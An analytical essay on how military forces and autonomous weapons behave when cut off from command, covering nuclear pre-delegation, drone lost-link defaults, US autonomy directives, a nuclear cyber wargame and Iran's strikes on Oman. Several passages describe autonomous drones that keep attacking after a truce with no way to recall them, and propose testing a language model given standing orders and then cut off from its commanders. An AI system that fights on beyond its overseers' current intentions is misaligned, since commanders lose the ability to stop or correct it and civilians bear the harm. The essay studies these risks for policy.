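A unit can fight on well without its headquarters if it carries its own ammunition, finds its own targets and already has permission to fire. These keep the ratio R high when links fail, but a superior can no longer withhold them to restrain the unit. A battery that has to request every target stops firing when its radio fails, even if its crew wants to continue, while one with its own drone, a stock of shells and standing permission keeps firing. Reducing a force's dependence on headquarters therefore makes it harder to paralyse but also removes a crude check on escalation.

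Escalation means that a war grows more intense or spreads to new weapons, places or countries. A cut-off unit can cause it by fighting on after its government has agreed to stop, by attacking someone its government wants to spare, or by taking the silence as a sign that a bigger attack has begun. The enemy that cut the links may also escalate if it believes it has made the other side harmless.

### Always and never

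Nuclear planners have worked on this problem the longest. They want weapons that always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these two demands the always/never dilemma. A lock or a second signature helps prevent unauthorized use, but if it fails, it can block a legitimate order.

Pre-delegation makes it more likely that forces can retaliate after losing contact with their leaders. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from Washington. Dual control reduces the risk of unauthorised use by requiring two people to act together to launch a weapon. Automatic retaliation needs no link to leaders because it relies on sensors to detect an attack. The Soviet Union came close to this in the 1980s with Perimeter,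 often called the Dead Hand, which could pass on launch orders after a strike had killed the leadership. By most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose ten people could each order retaliation. After a real surprise attack, each has a 50 per cent chance of being alive and able to do so. In a bad false alarm, each has a 1 per cent chance of concluding that the attack is real.

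| Who may order retaliation | Order possible after a real attack | Mistaken order in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | 50% | 1% |
| Any one of the ten | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| Any two of the ten together | 98.9% | 0.4% |

Pre-delegating launch authority to all ten makes retaliation almost certain but a mistaken launch nearly ten times as likely. Requiring two of them to agree lowers the probability of retaliation by one percentage point and makes a mistaken launch less likely than with a single leader.

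Real dual control would do worse than this for two reasons. Two survivors who cannot communicate cannot act together. False alarms also tend to start in a shared warning system, so mistakes would coincide, as they did for the ten hypothetical brigades that used the same AI model. If all ten people always judged the same false radar picture alike, requiring a second signature would add no protection.

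Conventional forces face a milder version of the dilemma, since a government can apologise for a stray shell and pay compensation. Armies therefore routinely delegate the use of conventional weapons.

### What a machine does when the signal drops

A person who loses contact can still pick up clues, such as television news of a ceasefire, but a drone has only the channels its engineers gave it. What it does after losing its link depends on its default setting, and each of the four common defaults carries a different risk.

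| Default | Risk while the war continues | Risk if the orders have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The enemy captures the machine, or disables many at once with a jammer | Small, unless it comes down somewhere dangerous |
| Return | The attack fails, and the flight home may reveal the launch site | Small, though the other side may mistake returning drones for a new attack |
| Hold | It burns fuel within range of enemy guns | It stays armed over the area while governments are trying to calm things down |
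| Continue | It attacks on old information, perhaps after civilians have moved in | It attacks after a truce, and nobody can recall it |

The first three defaults let the enemy weaken an attack easily by jamming. If an army sends 100 drones and jamming cuts off 60, only 40 attack if the drones are set to return when cut off, but all 100 attack if they are set to continue. Heavy jamming therefore pushes armies towards the riskiest default, which is to continue the attack.

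A drone programmed to "continue" after losing its link may fly on to a target that a person chose, or it may choose a new one. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives examples of both. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target the operator had selected even if the data link failed. In Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, Operation Spiderweb, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal. Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

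The most disputed case comes from a 2021 United Nations report, which described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer denies this and says that a person carries out the strikes.

How much harm a "continue" default can do also depends on how long the machine can operate. A drone with 40 minutes of battery could break a truce for 40 minutes, an uncrewed boat with a month's fuel for a month, and a sea mine, which in effect has the same default, for years. Designers can limit the danger by letting a machine continue only for a set time and within a set area before it must return.

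### What American rules require

The United States regulates such weapons through Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The 2012 version included a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Those that were part of an unmanned platform had to be designed so that they would not pick new targets if communications were degraded or lost.

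The replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains no such sentence but requires more broadly that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons finish their attacks within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of their commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from an operator. A weapon without a link cannot get that input, so it must break off when it reaches those limits, but it may carry on inside them.

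Suppose a commander sends a swarm to destroy radars in a ten-kilometre square over the next half-hour, and a ceasefire takes effect after ten minutes. A drone that has lost contact and hits a radar in the twenty-fifth minute is still within its assigned time and area. Whether the attack is consistent with the commander's intentions depends on whether that means his intentions at launch or at the time of the attack, which the directive leaves open.

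Part of the 2012 rule survives in the definitions. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it does not count as purely semi-autonomous. With some exceptions, such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if the military need is urgent. The practical change since 2012 may therefore be small, but designers no longer have an explicit instruction about lost links.

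One of the exceptions is a problem when links are severed. Weapons that defend a base against a sudden or overwhelming attack can skip the senior review if an operator supervises them, even if the weapons are not at the base. By definition, that operator must be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, including when a weapon fails. The directive includes jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A remote operator who lost the only link to a weapon could not end an engagement, so the safeguard would have to be built into the weapon.

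The directive also deliberately accepts some risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not as refusing to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and that they could operate where communications fail. An article in War on the Rocks argues that they are becoming critical for that reason, as American forces prepare for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. On this view, the important human judgement is the decision, before launch, whether to use the weapon. That works well for a short attack on a warship in open sea, but less well the longer the weapon stays out, because the facts behind the judgement change.

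Software that only recommends targets falls outside the directive, which covers weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that AI software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, its developers would have to show that the software's attacks stay within commanders' intentions, so they would have to decide what it should do when no commander can reach it.

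### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, or by about 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not seem to have published an updated version by early December, though it could have issued one without making it public.

The memorandum requires military AI to be both robust and controllable, and its definitions are close to the two criteria for judging a force that loses its links. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied conditions, including ones the designers did not intend, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A drone that fights on perfectly after losing contact is robust but not controllable until the link is restored. The memorandum does not rank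 the two requirements. In reaction to disputes like the one with Anthropic, it also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This protects against unwanted shutdowns but does not address units that will not stop.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to let people intervene or end an attack, and to have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. It would also forbid the use of AI to decide on launching or detonating a nuclear weapon, which would rule out an American Dead Hand run by AI. The Pentagon would have to keep a record of failures and near misses.

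When the committee approved the bill, its path through Congress was uncertain, and the House version left more to the Pentagon. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work as expected against a real enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funds by two thirds.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the memo came exactly two months after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. A single command could give all the services the same defaults for lost links, which would make isolated machines more predictable to their own side and to any enemy who worked out those defaults.

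### Cabinets that doubt their links

The best evidence on how leaders behave when command links look weak comes from a wargame reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). Over two years, 580 players in 115 teams took part, at sites including the US Naval War College, Stanford, and locations in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. More than half of the players were professionals with at least 15 years' experience, and about one in six described themselves as nuclear experts.

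Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed country with a neighbour of equal strength. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a disputed province, declares that it now rules there and hints at using nuclear weapons. In the second, the neighbour has invaded, and the players learn it is considering a nuclear first strike. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 possible actions, and then each player filled in a survey. No opponent responded to their moves, so the teams' choices were directly comparable.

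The researchers varied only what they told each team about the systems that carry nuclear orders. Some teams learned that they could hack the enemy's system and probably cut off its ability to launch, some learned that the enemy could do this to them, and others learned both or neither. The two descriptions had nearly identical wording, and both warned that nobody knew how long the effect would last.

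| What the team believed | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| It could cut the enemy's links | 41% | 21% |
| Each side could cut the other's | 38% | 11% |
| The enemy could cut its links | 28% | 0% |
| Neither could | 28% | 0% |
| All teams | 33% | 9% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81 per cent of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert. Almost 90 per cent of the teams that could attack the enemy's links did so, and the teams that knew only of their own weakness were the least likely to. So in this game, the side that expected to lose its links posed much less danger than the side that expected to cut them.

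The groups were small, with about 29 teams each if the researchers divided the teams evenly, so nuclear use at 21 and 11 per cent means roughly six teams and three. The difference between those two groups could easily be chance, and so could the gap in alert rates in the first scenario. But all nine or so teams that used nuclear weapons could attack the enemy's links, which is much harder to attribute to chance. If that ability made no difference, the probability of this result would be less than 1 in 500.

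Forty-three teams wrote in their second plan that they would try to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the hack alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned such attacks without it. Teams were so confident in the hack that over 30 per cent of those that had no such weapon included one in their plans anyway. Some players called it less escalatory because it was covert, although the victim would have seen its nuclear forces stop responding during an invasion.

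Many teams that worried about their own links turned to pre-delegation or automation, which is less visible but also dangerous. One team decided to give lower commanders authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and to tell the enemy so. Another would have announced that every nuclear site could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. A third wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Schneider and colleagues do not report how many teams did this.

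Retaliating for an attack on the network is the most worrying of these ideas because it treats losing contact as nuclear war. A software fault, a storm or a hack meant only to hinder ordinary operations could meet the condition for launch, and commanders could not reach the leaders who could explain the mistake. In the always/never example, this would raise the chance of a mistaken order in every row, because a false alarm would no longer need to look like incoming missiles.

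The game is limited evidence about severed links. The researchers threatened the links but never cut them, and all the players were at the top of the chain of command, so none played a subordinate who had lost contact, such as a submarine captain. Schneider and colleagues also made the hack far more powerful than they think a real one would be, and they note that it could work so well only against a highly centralised system with few backups.

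The players were people, but an AI-integrated headquarters might take advice from a language model. Having a model play the head of government would not show how it behaves when cut off, because a head of government has no superior to lose contact with. A useful test would give a model a lower-level command with weapons and standing orders, then cut its radio link and change the situation so that the orders no longer fit. Ullah and colleagues did part of this when limited radio range stopped some of their central commander's orders, but the defenders in that simulation had no truce to obey and no one they had to avoid harming. The number of intruders who got through measures how well a cut-off team fought, but it does not show whether the team would have stopped fighting.

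### Which networks invite which mistake

Schneider (2026) returned to the subject three years later in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, which offers no new data but tries to explain why experts disagree about whether cyberattacks make nuclear war more likely. She argues that the effect depends on the shape of the network under attack. She separates deliberate nuclear use, which a government chooses for advantage, from inadvertent use, which grows out of a conventional war that neither side meant to turn nuclear, and from accidents, in which nobody chose to use the weapon.

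| | Few large hubs | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional forces share the network | Inadvertent use most likely | Accidental use most likely |
| Separate networks | Deliberate use most likely | Most resilient, but slowest and most expensive |

If a command system depends on a few separate hubs, an attacker may be tempted to strike first because he knows exactly what he is hitting and can expect a large effect. If those hubs also serve conventional forces, he may hit them to win a tank battle, and the victim may interpret the strike as an attempt to blind its nuclear forces. A large, tangled network is hard to knock out, but its own operators may not understand what a fault means.

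This qualifies the advice in the wargame study, which recommended networks with fewer hubs and more paths to make attackers less certain. Schneider still favours such networks, but her table implies that spreading out a shared network replaces one danger with another unless the nuclear part is also separate. Separate networks cost more, and armed forces are increasingly using satellites and data centres that serve both nuclear and conventional missions. She finds that modern warning networks cope well with losing individual sensors, partly because AI can fill gaps in the data, but that the few centres which process the data are becoming more valuable targets.

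She considers false data more dangerous than lost communication. Cutting off a command centre is very difficult, and many of the methods would work only briefly because of backups. Small changes to the data could make operators distrust everything on their screens, or believe something false while their forces are on high alert. The algorithms that sort the data are especially vulnerable to such changes because users cannot easily check how the algorithms reached a result. If she is right, AI in a command system raises the risk of escalation mostly through corrupted links.

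Her argument is plausible but hard to test, since it concerns events that have never happened. It also depends on how people react to confusing information, and she finds the record on that encouraging. People have mostly been cautious in wargames and in the false alarms of the Cold War.

### Oman and the other neighbours

The closest thing to a field case is Iran's fire on the six Gulf monarchies after Iran's leaders died. The targets included Oman, which had hosted talks between Tehran and Washington. Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, said isolated units had carried out the strikes on Oman. Mosaic defence was intended to let units fight without Tehran. If Araghchi's explanation is true, Tehran lost control of some of them, and they attacked a country he wanted to spare.

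Someone may instead have ordered the strikes. Araghchi had a strong reason to blame isolation, since doing so let Iran hit a neighbour and disown the attack. Strikes on six countries in one day look more like a shared plan than scattered crews making the same mistake. If isolation had been the main cause, attacks on the neighbours should have faded as contact returned, but they were still going on in July, well after the IRGC's leaders had probably regained control.

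The reversal of the president's order to halt attacks on neighbours also suggests that somebody with authority wanted the strikes to continue. If crews had kept firing only because they had not heard the order, nobody would have needed to reverse it. The IRGC answers to the supreme leader, whose place an interim council was filling in early March, so its commanders may not have regarded the president's order as binding. In that case the failure came from a divided government, and a perfect radio network would not have prevented it.

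The two readings can both be partly true. If prewar instructions told crews to hit American bases across the Gulf, then the government did order the strikes, and isolation only kept it from quickly taking Oman off the list. This is probably the best account of the first days, though it rests on motive and timing, and no order or log has been published. If it is right, the Iranian case is a warning about pre-delegation in particular, because the crews need not have disobeyed anyone and the mistake was in general instructions that nobody had revised for the war that came.

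An AI-enabled force could make that mistake more uniformly. Some of the 31 provincial commanders might read the instruction differently and leave Oman alone, but machines that shared one model would probably all act the same way.

### When isolation restrains

Isolation can also make leaders and soldiers hold back. In the wargame, 60 per cent of the players whose teams knew only of their own weakness thought it had made them more careful with nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 48 per cent thought so in the second. Some doubted that their weapons would launch at all, and one admitted to "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". The fear that a country will use its weapons before it loses them, a common worry in writing about such attacks, hardly appeared, and no team's plan tied nuclear use to fear about its own links.

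Real forces have also held back. Hezbollah never fired its feared salvos after losing its commanders, and most Iraqi soldiers went home in 2003. In an army that punishes initiative, as Saddam's did, a commander who receives no orders has good reason not to act. Attackers call this restraint paralysis, and a government that trains its officers to act without orders gives up some of it.

It is doubtful how far the restraint shown in the wargame applies to isolated units. The cautious teams played cabinets that still had their links, had time to talk, and were not under missile attack. A battery commander under fire has neither time nor colleagues from other ministries, and he may already hold the authority that the cabinets were reluctant to use. Some of the cautious teams also planned to delegate that authority or automate it, which would have moved the decision from hesitant people to other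 people or machines.

The best-known case of an isolated crew with a nuclear weapon is the Soviet submarine B-59, during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 American ships dropped small explosive charges to force it to the surface. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow, and the Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer aboard later recalled that the captain, thinking war might have begun, ordered the torpedo made ready, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped to calm him. Others who served in the flotilla have disputed how close the crew came to firing. In every account, the men aboard decided among themselves not to fire, since no order could reach them.
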